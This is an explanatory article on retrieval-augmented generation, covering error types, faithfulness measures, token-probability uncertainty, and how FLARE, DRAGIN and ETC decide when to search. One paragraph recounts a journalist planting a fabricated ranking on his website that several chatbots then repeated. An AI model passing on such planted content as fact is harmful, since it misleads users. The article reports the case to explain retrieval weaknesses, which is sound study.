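# Active retrieval (FLARE and its successors) and uncertainty filtering in retrieval-augmented generation

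## Retrieval-augmented generation and how it goes wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents from an outside collection and adds them to a language model's input before the model generates text. Without retrieval, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state from the weights it acquired in training. This knowledge stops at the date when training ended, is patchy on obscure subjects and includes nothing from private sources such as a hospital's records. RAG supplies the missing material when the model is used. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes RAG as the dominant design for applications that need knowledge from outside a model's training data.

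RAG systems still make mistakes, and two kinds of methods try to catch them. Active retrieval (also called adaptive or dynamic RAG) decides case by case whether to search, when, and what to search for, often by measuring how uncertain the model is about the words it is generating. FLARE (2023) is the best-known example. Filters use similar signals to remove irrelevant passages before the model reads them, or to remove doubtful statements before the user sees them.

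### The pipeline

Before a RAG system can answer questions, developers cut each document into short passages for it to search. The organisers of the RAG track at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, split about 11 million web documents into overlapping ten-sentence passages, starting a new one every five sentences. This produced 113.5 million passages, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, according to Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*.

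A retriever scores passages against the question and returns the best few. Some retrievers match keywords. BM25, the standard formula, scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection and correcting for long passages. Other retrievers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces for the question and each passage. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the retriever picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Keyword matching fails when the question and passage use different words for the same thing, while embeddings can fail to distinguish exact names and codes from similar ones, so Leung and colleagues suggest combining the two. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes each candidate together with the question and reorders the list.

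The system then pastes the top passages into the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. If x is the question and D(x) the passages retrieved for it, the answer is LM([D(x), x]), where the square brackets mean text joined end to end. This notation is slightly simplified from *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FLARE. This arrangement, called single retrieval, searches once, using the user's question, before the model writes anything. It is the baseline for nearly every experiment in the field.

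Small decisions early in the pipeline can ruin the answer. Leung and colleagues asked their test system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. One passage gave the reason, which is that the country faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form, but it referred to the Philippines only as "the country". The retriever gave the passage a low score and did not pass it to the model.

### Four errors

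The simplest error is a missing search. In an example from *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model had to name the country of the football club Sul América Esporte Clube. It ran no search, reasoned loosely about Brazilian leagues and never gave a definite answer. Wu and colleagues studied two models that issue their own search queries, R1-Searcher and Search-R1. In the steps where the models did not search, R1-Searcher was wrong 63% of the time and Search-R1 34%. These figures are best read as upper limits on the errors caused by missing searches, since some steps presumably failed because of bad reasoning that no document would have fixed. The models also searched needlessly. In 20.2% and 27.7% of their search steps, respectively, they could have answered correctly from parametric knowledge and the preceding text.

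A search can also return a distracting passage, which does not contain the answer but pulls the model towards a wrong one. When asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, Leung's system answered the New York Stock Exchange. The collection did not contain the answer, but highly ranked passages mentioned New York. Needless searching can therefore lead to wrong answers as well as waste time. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at abstaining (declining to answer) on questions that had no answer.

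A retrieved passage can also be relevant but false. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (February 2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described spending 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters. The page based the ranking on a championship that does not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

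No model had prior information about Germain's subject. When a model does have prior information, a false passage conflicts with its parametric knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from those between passages and those within the parametric knowledge itself, where a model gives different answers to rewordings of one question. Whether the model follows the false passage depends heavily on how the passage reads. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. Models kept to their trained answer 47% of the time when researchers merely swapped a name in a passage, but followed the text 96% of the time when researchers supplied fluent text arguing for the false answer. The same paper cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it could answer from parametric knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when highly plausible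 context contradicted that knowledge.

The last error occurs when the model writes a statement that no passage supports. For example, Leung's system added Parkinson's disease when summarising the medical history of a patient listed as K. Mendoza, who had been generally healthy before his symptoms began.

Fabrication of this kind, which dominates public discussion of AI errors, was a small part of what Leung and colleagues found. Of 832 wrong answers on an English test set covering finance, law and medicine, their automatic classifier attributed 34 to fabrication, 178 to misreading of retrieved text, and about 61% to retrieval or the way documents were split. These shares are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators on the responsible stage only 57.8% of the time. Still, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which drew its own classification from more than 150 papers, also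 attributes errors to retrieval (40.9%) more often than to generation (30.9%).

Some errors remain even with better search. When Leung and colleagues split the documents more sensibly and passed more passages to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 and the share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%, but the errors attributed to generation rose from 272 to 288.

### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

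Faithfulness and factual accuracy are separate properties of a RAG answer. An answer is faithful if the retrieved passages support it, and factually accurate if it is true, whether or not the passages support it.

The hot-dog answer was false but faithful to the page the chatbots used. An answer can also be correct when the retrieved passages don't support it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, yet a model gave the right role, presumably from parametric knowledge. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passages did not contain enough information to answer. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes/no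 questions, but a test of accuracy alone gives full credit for all the correct answers.

A response that abstains by truthfully reporting missing evidence is faithful, but it counts as incorrect if the question was answerable (*Orbit AI*, 2026). A response can also contain the expected answer alongside unsupported claims.

A model that stays closer to a supplied document is not necessarily better at getting facts about the world right, either. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models on one benchmark for the first quality and others for the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best document score, 74.2%, compared with 69.0% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. On questions that call for web search, however, the older model scored 63.9% and the newer one 83.8%. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% on search questions but only 36.2% on documents. An experiment that measures only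 one of these qualities therefore does not establish the other.

Some papers define "faithfulness" more strictly. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) counts a citation as faithful only if the model relied on the cited document to produce the statement, rather than writing from parametric knowledge and attaching a matching source afterwards. Up to 57% of the citations examined were unfaithful by this definition. Most RAG evaluations check only whether the passage supports the answer.

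### How researchers measure the two

The usual measure of factual accuracy is exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to a reference answer after light normalisation, such as ignoring capitals and punctuation. EM is easy to compute and involves no judgement, but it can mark correct answers wrong. For example, one FACTS question asks for the home town of the musician Kevin Abstract, and the reference answer is "Corpus Christi, Texas", so "Corpus Christi" scores zero. Joren and colleagues used a language model to compare answers for this reason.

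To measure faithfulness, a person or a program has to compare an answer's statements with the retrieved passages. At TREC 2024, human judges from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared answer sentences with the first passage each one cited and labelled the support as full (1 point), partial (0.5) or none (0). Thakur and colleagues turn these labels into two scores. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one with no citation. Weighted precision divides the points by the number of citations, 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences, 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, so leaving out citations lowers recall.

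Human labelling is slow, so most studies instead use a support checker, a model that judges whether a passage supports a statement. *Listen to the Context* (2025) describes three steps for checking long answers: splitting the answer into single claims, finding evidence for each claim, and deciding whether the evidence supports it. The score is the percentage of supported claims. It measures faithfulness if the evidence comes from the passages given to the model that wrote the answer, and factual accuracy if the evidence comes from a whole reference collection that the researchers take to be true.

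It is unclear how far such checkers can be trusted. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a human judge, working independently, chose the same one of the three labels in 56% of cases, and that GPT-4o was more lenient. But when a second human re-examined a sample of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the first judge only about a third of the time, so some of the disagreement came from errors in the human labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* tested the faithfulness score of RAGAS, a popular evaluation toolkit, on 400 answers that experts had confirmed as unfaithful. At a threshold of 0.7, the score flagged only 36.8% of them. A rise of a point or two in an automatic faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a system has become more faithful.

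### Token probability, entropy, calibration and AUROC

Measures like these need a reference answer or a judge. A deployed system often has neither, so it must rely on signals from the model itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The token probability is the probability it assigned to the token it then wrote. Wu and colleagues, for example, use the lowest token probability in a search query as the model's confidence in that query.

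Entropy measures the spread of probabilities across all possible next tokens, not just the probability of the chosen one. It is calculated as H = −Σ p ln p, in units called nats. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33 nats. Four equally likely tokens give ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Entropy can differ even when the chosen token's probability is the same. A token with probability 0.5 may have a single alternative that also has 0.5, which gives 0.69 nats, or fifty alternatives with 0.01 each, which gives 2.65 nats.

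Neither number is a probability that the statement is true. How well they indicate truth depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Jiang and colleagues justify FLARE's searches at low-probability tokens by citing earlier findings that large models tend to be well calibrated, so that low probability often indicates missing knowledge.

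Researchers usually test an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainty 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones have 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75; guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on order, halving every score would leave it unchanged. But a trigger (the rule that decides when to search) with a threshold of 0.5 would then never start a search, since all four scores would fall below it. A good AUROC therefore does not guarantee that a fixed threshold will carry over from one model or subject to another.

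### One search, regular searches and active retrieval

Retrieving once works when the question names what to look for. It struggles with multi-hop questions, whose answers need facts from two or more passages. One example is "Why did the founder of Versus die?", from 2WikiMultihopQA, a test set built from Wikipedia articles. A search with those words may find the fashion label Versus, but the page on how Gianni Versace died may not mention the label. In *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Ai and colleagues (2025) attribute this weakness to the assumption that a system can collect everything relevant in advance, when the information it needs changes as it generates the answer.

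Most experiments on active retrieval use multi-hop test sets. Besides 2WikiMultihopQA, the common ones are HotpotQA, also built from Wikipedia, MuSiQue, which chains two to four simple questions into one, and Bamboogle, a small hand-written set. StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require unstated background facts ("Would a pear sink in water?"), is often used alongside them. The passages that come with such questions are often inadequate. Joren and colleagues judged them insufficient for 55.4% of their MuSiQue sample. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) found that a second retrieval with reranking raised accuracy by 25.3% where the first had missed the needed passage, but made almost no difference where the passage had been retrieved and did not state the needed fact. The latter happened in 27.3% of all hops.

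Jiang and colleagues define active retrieval in general terms. Let x be the user's input and y the text written so far. At each step the system builds a query from both, q = qry(x, y), and fetches the passages D(q). The model then continues the text, LM([D(q), x, y]), until the next search or the end of the answer. At the start y is empty and the query is the question, so single retrieval is the case in which the system never searches again. Each new set of passages replaces the old one to keep the input within the model's length limit. In the Versus example, once the model has written that Gianni Versace founded the label, his name is in y and can be used in the next query.

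The form does not specify when to search or how to build q. Older systems search at fixed intervals, either every 16 tokens or after every sentence, and use the text they have just generated as the query. Jiang and colleagues reimplemented both schemes with a GPT-3.5 model and tested them on up to 500 questions per test set. The figures are exact-match scores, which measure accuracy rather than faithfulness.

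| Searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 72.9 |
| Once, with the question | 39.4 | 68.6 |
| Every 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 |
| Every sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 |

On the multi-hop questions, a single search helped a lot, but searching at fixed intervals added little more. The best gain over a single search was 3.8 points, or at most 19 questions. On StrategyQA, all of these searches did worse than no search. Jiang and colleagues offer two reasons why fixed intervals disappoint. The last sentence is a poor query if the next one concerns a different person or fact, and a search may come when the model doesn't need one. FLARE instead drafts the next sentence and searches when the draft contains a low-probability token.

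A system can guard against these failures at three points. It can choose when to search, which addresses both missing and needless searches. It can choose which passages to add to the prompt, mainly to keep out distracting ones. It can also check the output before releasing it, then correct or delete unsupported statements or withhold the answer. False passages are the hardest to handle at all three points. With Germain's page, searching was the right decision because the model had nothing to go on, the page was directly on topic, and a support checker would have found that the answer matched its source.

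## How FLARE decides when to retrieve and what to search for

FLARE (Forward-Looking Active REtrieval augmented generation) drafts the next sentence, then checks the probability of each token in the draft to decide whether to search. If it searches, it builds the query from the draft. The method needs no training and works with any model that returns token probabilities.

Jiang and colleagues described two versions of FLARE. The name normally refers to the first, direct FLARE, which performed better. In the second, a prompt teaches the model to write its own search calls.

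### From draft to accepted sentence

Direct FLARE begins with the same search as single retrieval, and the model drafts the first sentence from the question x and its passages D(x), ŝ = LM([D(x), x]). It drafts each later sentence without passages, using only the question and the text so far, ŝ = LM([x, y]). The trigger depends on leaving the passages out, because with them in the input, a high probability might mean only that the model was copying. A draft written without passages reflects the model's parametric knowledge and anything that earlier passages contributed to y.

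To obtain one sentence, the system generates 64 tokens, which is longer than most sentences, runs a standard sentence splitter over them, keeps the first sentence and throws the rest away. It then compares every token in that sentence with a threshold θ:

- If all tokens in ŝ have a probability of at least θ, the next sentence is ŝ.
- Otherwise, the next sentence is LM([D(q), x, y]), where q is a query built from ŝ.

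In the first case, the system adds the draft to the answer unchanged, without searching. In the second, the system retrieves passages for q and places them before the question, and the model rewrites the sentence. The system then adds the new sentence to the answer and discards the passages, and the model drafts the next sentence without them. This process repeats until the answer is complete.

The system never searches after the start if θ is 0, and searches for every sentence if θ is 1. Jiang and colleagues tuned θ on separate development questions and chose 0.8 for 2WikiMultihopQA and two test sets with long answers, and 0.4 for StrategyQA. A threshold of 0.8 is strict, since a sentence avoids a search only if the model gives every token a probability of at least 0.8. If two synonyms fit equally well and get 0.5 each, the sentence triggers a search whichever one the model picks.

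### Building the query

The simplest query is the draft itself. But the system searches only when the draft may be wrong, and a wrong name in the query can retrieve passages about the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues offer two remedies, both using a second threshold, β, which they set to 0.4 in all their main experiments.

One remedy is masking, in which the system deletes every token with a probability below β and searches with what is left. The other is question generation, in which the system gives each unbroken run of tokens below β to a second model, gpt-3.5-turbo, together with the user's input and the text so far. The second model writes a question that the run would answer. The system searches once for each question and interleaves the results into a single ranked list. Jiang and colleagues used masking on 2WikiMultihopQA and StrategyQA, and question generation on the two test sets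 with long answers.

With the search threshold θ at 0.8 and the masking threshold β at 0.4, a token with probability 0.6 triggers a search but stays in the query. If no token falls below 0.4, the system searches with the complete draft, including the token that triggered the search. On StrategyQA both thresholds are 0.4, so whenever a doubtful draft triggers a search, at least one token is removed from the query.

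### A worked example

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for a summary about Joe Biden. Suppose that after an opening sentence, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania". He actually attended the University of Delaware. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Joe | Biden | attended | the | University | of | Pennsylvania |
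|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

Six tokens are above the threshold of 0.8, but "Pennsylvania" is at 0.31, so the system searches. Since 0.31 is also below β, masking deletes the word and leaves "Joe Biden attended the University of". This is a better query than the full draft for a keyword retriever such as BM25, because it still matches pages about Biden's education but no longer favours pages that mention Pennsylvania. If the retrieved passages cover his degree, the model can rewrite the sentence correctly. Kuka's tutorial, *FLARE / Active RAG*, gives the corrected version as "Joe Biden graduated from the University of Delaware in 1965." The system then drops the passages, and the model drafts the next sentence without them.

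In the question method, the question depends on where the doubtful span begins and ends. Jiang and colleagues treat the university's whole name as the span, which leads to the question "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" With the probabilities above, only "Pennsylvania" falls below β, and a model that has to write a question with that answer could easily ask about a state. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a version of FLARE that pads each doubtful span with two tokens by default, which here would extend the span to "University of Pennsylvania".

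LangChain's default threshold, however, is 0.2, so 0.31 counts as confident and the false sentence goes into the answer without a search. The same would happen under the original settings if the model had given "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.85. At 0.6, the original system would search, but "Pennsylvania" would still be in the query.

### The effect of sentence length

A single token below θ is enough to trigger a search, so long sentences trigger more searches than short ones, even if the model is equally confident per token. If each token independently has a probability p of falling below θ, a sentence of n tokens triggers a search with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, a 20-token sentence triggers a search 33% of the time and a 40-token sentence 55% of the time.

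Two percent is plausible. Jiang and colleagues report that 30% to 60% of sentences triggered a search on average, depending on the task. For 20-token sentences, the formula converts those shares to a per-token probability of 1.8% to 4.5%. Tokens are not independent, since doubtful ones presumably cluster in names and dates. This clustering lowers the share of sentences that trigger a search at a given p, but it doesn't change the direction of the effect.

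Some of the increase is reasonable, because longer sentences tend to contain more facts. But the rule also counts tokens unrelated to facts. *SH2* (2024) coloured each token in its sample texts by the probability that three Llama and Mistral models gave it. Most of the improbable tokens were content words, as FLARE's designers would hope, but "All", "on" and "in" also had low probabilities in some places. A preposition can be hard to predict because the sentence could continue in several ways, all of them true. A search triggered by such a token takes time and may bring in a distracting passage.

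A score that averages over several tokens would depend less on length, because it can rise as the text grows, while the lowest single-token probability can only stay the same or fall. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, measure a model's confidence in a piece of reasoning by averaging the probabilities of the least likely 10% of its tokens, though they use the score to rank reasoning, not to start searches.

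### Prompting the model to write search calls

In the prompted version of FLARE, the model triggers a search by writing a search call as it generates text. The prompt first shows how to write a call in the middle of a sentence. In one example about the flag of Ghana, a call for "Ghana flag red meaning" comes just before the words that explain the colour red. The prompt then gives worked examples of the actual task, with an instruction to combine the two skills. Whenever the model writes a call, the system pauses generation, runs the search and puts the results in front of the user's input, where they stay until the next call.

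The model tended to write too few search calls on its own, so Jiang and colleagues added 2.0 to the logit of the opening bracket that begins a call. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and adding 2.0 multiplies the odds of a bracket by e², or about 7.4. Too many calls disrupted the answer, so the researchers also removed each call from the text after running it and blocked the bracket for the next few tokens.

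Even with both corrections, this version scored 42.4 EM on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0 for direct FLARE. Jiang and colleagues could not train the GPT-3.5 model they were using, so it had to learn search calls from its prompt. They concluded that general instructions and a few examples are a poor way to teach it to search.

### The 2023 experiments

Jiang and colleagues ran their tests in April 2023 on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI has since retired. Most of the test sets had 500 examples, but StrategyQA had 229. They retrieved documents from Wikipedia with BM25, except on WikiAsp, where they used Bing. They gave the model a few documents at a time, from two on 2WikiMultihopQA to five on WikiAsp.

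Two of the test sets require long answers. ASQA has ambiguous questions, and a good answer covers every reading. For example, "Where do the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games?" could be answered with a city, a sports complex or a stadium. Because even people often struggle to spot the ambiguity, Jiang and colleagues added a second setting with a hint about what is ambiguous. WikiAsp asks for a summary of given aspects of a subject, such as the academics and history of a school in Oregon. Its reference summaries come from Wikipedia, so the researchers removed Wikipedia and related sites from the Bing results.

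The table gives exact match scores for every test set except WikiAsp, which is scored with UniEval, an automatic measure of factual consistency. "Best fixed interval" is the higher score of the two older schemes, which search every 16 tokens or after every sentence.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | ASQA with hint | WikiAsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 40.1 | 47.1 |
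| Single retrieval | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 |
| Best fixed interval | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 44.7 | 52.6 |
| Question decomposition | 47.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 46.2 | 53.4 |

FLARE came first on every test set, but its margins varied widely. On 2WikiMultihopQA it beat single retrieval by 11.6 points, or 58 questions out of 500. The closest competitor was question decomposition, in which people write sub-questions into the examples in the prompt, and the model learns from them to generate its own and search for each. To find out which of two men lived longer, for example, it generates a question about how old each was when he died. FLARE beat this method by 3.2 points, or 16 questions, without needing handwritten sub-questions.

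StrategyQA is the only test set in the table on which single retrieval lowered the score. FLARE raised the score to 77.3, a gain of 4.4 points over no retrieval. That gain amounts to ten of the 229 questions, and each score has a standard error of nearly three points, so it could partly be luck.

On the long-answer datasets, FLARE scored only slightly higher than single retrieval, by 1.3 points on ASQA (3.0 with the hint) and 1.0 on WikiAsp. Jiang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the open-ended tasks, whose answers are harder to write and score. A multi-hop question has one short answer reached through a clear chain of steps, so the model's drafts stay on topic and make good queries.

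FLARE brought no significant gain on two further test sets, Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5. Wizard of Wikipedia consists of conversations in which a reply averages about 20 tokens, or roughly one sentence. Because FLARE writes its first draft with the passages from the initial search already in the input, on such short replies it amounts to single retrieval with an occasional second search. ELI5 consists of open-ended questions that call for in-depth explanations, and neither FLARE nor single retrieval was significantly better on it than no retrieval. Jiang and colleagues point to earlier work on how hard it is to tie such answers to documents and to score them.

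The exact-match results measure factual accuracy. UniEval measures factual consistency, which is closer to faithfulness, but no experiment had a person or a support checker compare each of FLARE's statements with the passages it had retrieved. The 2023 results therefore show more correct answers, but they don't establish whether the answers became more faithful to their sources.

### Which parts of the design matter

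FLARE changes both the timing of searches and the content of queries. Further tests by Jiang and colleagues help to separate the two.

In one FLARE experiment, the system searched at every sentence and only the query varied. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searching with the previous sentence gave 39.0 exact match (EM), while searching with a draft of the next sentence gave 48.8. On ASQA with the hint, the scores were 42.5 and 45.9. Extending the query beyond the last 32 tokens of earlier text lowered the score on 2WikiMultihopQA. The last 16 and 32 tokens scored 43.2 and 43.6, while the last 48 scored 40.0 and the whole text so far scored 39.0.

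Masking raised scores a little more, by up to 2.2 points (11 questions) on 2WikiMultihopQA. Searching with the complete draft scored 48.8 there, and deleting tokens with probabilities below 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 scored 49.8, 51.0 and 50.6. This supports the idea that wrong words in the query hurt retrieval, but the drop at 0.6 is too small to show that this threshold removes too many tokens. Question generation performed about as well as masking, scoring 46.2 against 45.7 on ASQA with the hint and the same 53.4 on WikiAsp. Masking seems preferable because each generated question needs an extra call to a second model.

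To study the timing, the researchers raised θ from 0, where the system never searches, to 1, where it searches for every sentence. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy rose until about 60% of sentences triggered a search and then levelled off. Searching less often therefore saved work but did not make the answers more accurate, so most of FLARE's lead over single retrieval on that test set must come from its queries. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell once more than half of the sentences triggered a search, because the model could already answer 72.9% of the questions without documents and unneeded passages interfered with its reasoning.

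Jiang and colleagues recommend retrieving for 40% to 80% of sentences. A developer can control that share only through θ, and the θ needed depends on the model, the subject and the length of the sentences. They used two very different values, 0.8 and 0.4, with the same model.

### What it costs

Single retrieval needs one search and one call to the model. FLARE needs a call for every draft and another for every rewrite. Jiang and colleagues warn on their code's GitHub page that experiments are relatively expensive for this reason. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) ran FLARE with Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of questions with short answers. It made between 2.1 and 5.1 model calls and between 1.4 and 4.1 searches per question, depending on the set, and HotpotQA required the most of both.

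These counts omit some of the computation. Each draft is 64 tokens long, so for a 20-token sentence the model generates more than three times as much text as the system keeps. The model must also reprocess the question and the answer so far whenever new passages are added. A language model's internal representation of each token depends on all the text before it. Normally the model can store these representations and reuse them as the text grows, but FLARE puts new passages at the front of the input, which makes the stored ones invalid. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an architecture that encodes the passages separately could avoid this repetition.

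The user also has to wait, because the model writes nothing during a search. Zhang and Pei (2026) report in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an external search typically takes 100 to 500 milliseconds. In their tests, also with Llama 3.1 8B, the median search took 125 milliseconds. FLARE took 6.8 seconds per question on average, while the model without retrieval took 2.3. Zhang and Pei's system reduced the wait to 5.2 seconds by predicting when the model is about to become uncertain and starting the search a few tokens early, while the model keeps writing.

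### Where the design is weak

FLARE can only work as intended if low probability goes with missing knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should be close to calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. But they also point out that developers later tune models to do well on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If this pressure also makes the token probabilities of guesses higher, a threshold that suited a model before the later training will let too many guesses through without retrieval.

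Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that FLARE's signal poorly separates questions that Llama 3.1 8B can answer without documents from those it cannot. The AUROC (0.5 is guessing) ranged from 0.51 on MuSiQue to 0.62 on 2WikiMultihopQA. This tests the trigger only indirectly, because the trigger judges sentences rather than whole questions. But a weak signal would help explain why FLARE was less accurate than single retrieval on four of their six test sets.

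FLARE searches only when the model gives a token low probability, so it misses errors the model makes confidently, and even a well-calibrated model makes some. It can catch errors like those Kalai and colleagues got when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. The model gave three different wrong dates, so it had presumably spread its probability over many dates, and a low-probability token would have triggered a search.

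Such errors are not rare. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the wording around each question until the model gave a wrong answer. Across three models with seven to nine billion parameters, 9% to 43% of these wrong answers came with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that the same confident errors recur across different settings, which suggests they are not random. In both studies the models answered without documents, as FLARE's model does when it drafts. Raising θ reduces the number of accepted errors, but a threshold high enough to catch a false name generated with probability 0.95 would start a search for almost every sentence.

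FLARE also depends on access to token probabilities, so a developer using an API that returns only text has nothing to compare with θ. The prompted version does not need probabilities to trigger retrieval, but Jiang and colleagues' corrections to it require control over the scores of individual tokens.

After a search, FLARE accepts the model's rewritten sentence whatever its token probabilities are and whether or not the passages support it. In the Biden example, a search might return only a page about a relative who studied somewhere else, and the model could then write down the wrong university. The false sentence would become part of the answer y and influence every later draft and query. Applying θ again would be a poor safeguard, since uncertainty tends to fall once passages are in the input, even when they do not help. FLARE has no component that checks whether the passages support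 the new sentence.

Accepting a draft without searching also hurts faithfulness, because the sentence then has no retrieved passage to support it, unless it is the first in the answer. If 30% to 60% of sentences trigger a search, the other 40% to 70% rest mostly on parametric knowledge. They may well be true, but a user who wants a source for each statement will not get one, and they would count as unsupported under a score such as the weighted recall used at TREC.

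## Later methods that trigger retrieval during generation

FLARE's trigger reacts to every improbable token, including prepositions, and misses errors the model makes confidently. Four later methods keep its basic loop, in which the model writes, the system checks for signs that the text may be wrong, and the model rewrites the text after a search. They differ mainly in the signal that triggers the search. DRAGIN weights each token's uncertainty by its influence on later text. ETC tracks the change in uncertainty from token to token, and SeaKR compares the model's internal states across repeated drafts. QuCo-RAG counts names in the training data instead of using the model's confidence. None requires retraining the language model. Their tests measured factual accuracy, mostly by exact match (EM), and did not check whether the retrieved passages supported the answers.

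### DRAGIN: entropy weighted by attention

Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, argue that an uncertain token justifies a search only if it carries meaning and later text depends on it. They measure dependence with attention weights. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much that token contributes to the computation. DRAGIN's score for a token is

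S = H × a × s

where H is the entropy at that token, a is the largest attention weight that any later token gives it, and s is 0 for stopwords (common words such as "of" and "the") and 1 for everything else. The system searches when S exceeds a threshold θ.

In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the question is how many people the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs can seat. The model drafted "The Androscoggin Bank Colisée has a seating capacity of 4,250." Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gave "4,250" a probability of 0.3 and seven other figures 0.1 each, and that the number counts as one token. The entropy is 0.3 × 1.204 + 7 × 0.1 × 2.303, or about 1.97 nats. If the largest attention weight the number receives from a later token is 0.65, its score is 1.97 × 0.65 × 1 = 1.28. This exceeds 1.2, the threshold Su and colleagues used for Llama-2-13B-chat on HotpotQA, so the system searches.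 With a weight of 0.3, the score would be 0.59 and the system would not search. A stop word such as "of" would score 0 whatever its entropy.

A token's score depends on later tokens, so the system cannot calculate it when the model writes that token. It therefore lets the model write ahead, scores the draft, and cuts it at the token that triggered the search. It then adds three passages to the prompt, and the model continues from the cut.

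DRAGIN also uses attention to build the query. It takes the 25 or 35 earlier tokens that the model attended to most when writing the doubtful token, and puts them in their original order. In the arena example, this produced the query "seat Androscoggin Bank Colisée seating capacity", and the top passage gave the correct figure, 3,677. FLARE had searched one sentence earlier, because "Lewiston", "home", "Androscoggin" and "Bank" had low probabilities. It then masked these words, although they were all correct, and the remaining query, "The arena where the Maineiacs played their games is the Colisée", retrieved nothing useful.

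The method needs attention weights, which some commercial APIs do not return. Like FLARE, it can also miss errors that the model makes confidently. No attention weight exceeds 1, so a token's score cannot exceed its entropy. If the model writes a false name with an entropy of 0.1, the name scores at most 0.1, however much later text depends on it.

### ETC: changes in entropy

Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, found that DRAGIN often searches too late, after the model has written something false. Their method, ETC (Entropy-Trend Constraint), retrieves when entropy changes suddenly rather than when entropy is high.

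If three successive tokens, leaving out stopwords, have entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the first differences are 0.1 and 0.6, and the second difference, the change between those two, is 0.5. An entropy of 0.9 could never reach a DRAGIN threshold of 1.2, but ETC would already search here if its threshold, α, were 0.5 or lower and no smoothing were applied.

ETC smooths the signal so that one odd token does not trigger a search. It takes a weighted average of the latest two second differences, with less weight on the one further from the mean of all second differences so far. For example, if the second differences have been 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, their mean is 0.4. The latest value is twice as far from the mean as the one before, so its weight is ⅓, and the smoothed value is 1.0 × ⅓ + 0.1 × ⅔ = 0.4. ETC searches if the magnitude of the smoothed value reaches α, and it builds the query as DRAGIN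 does.

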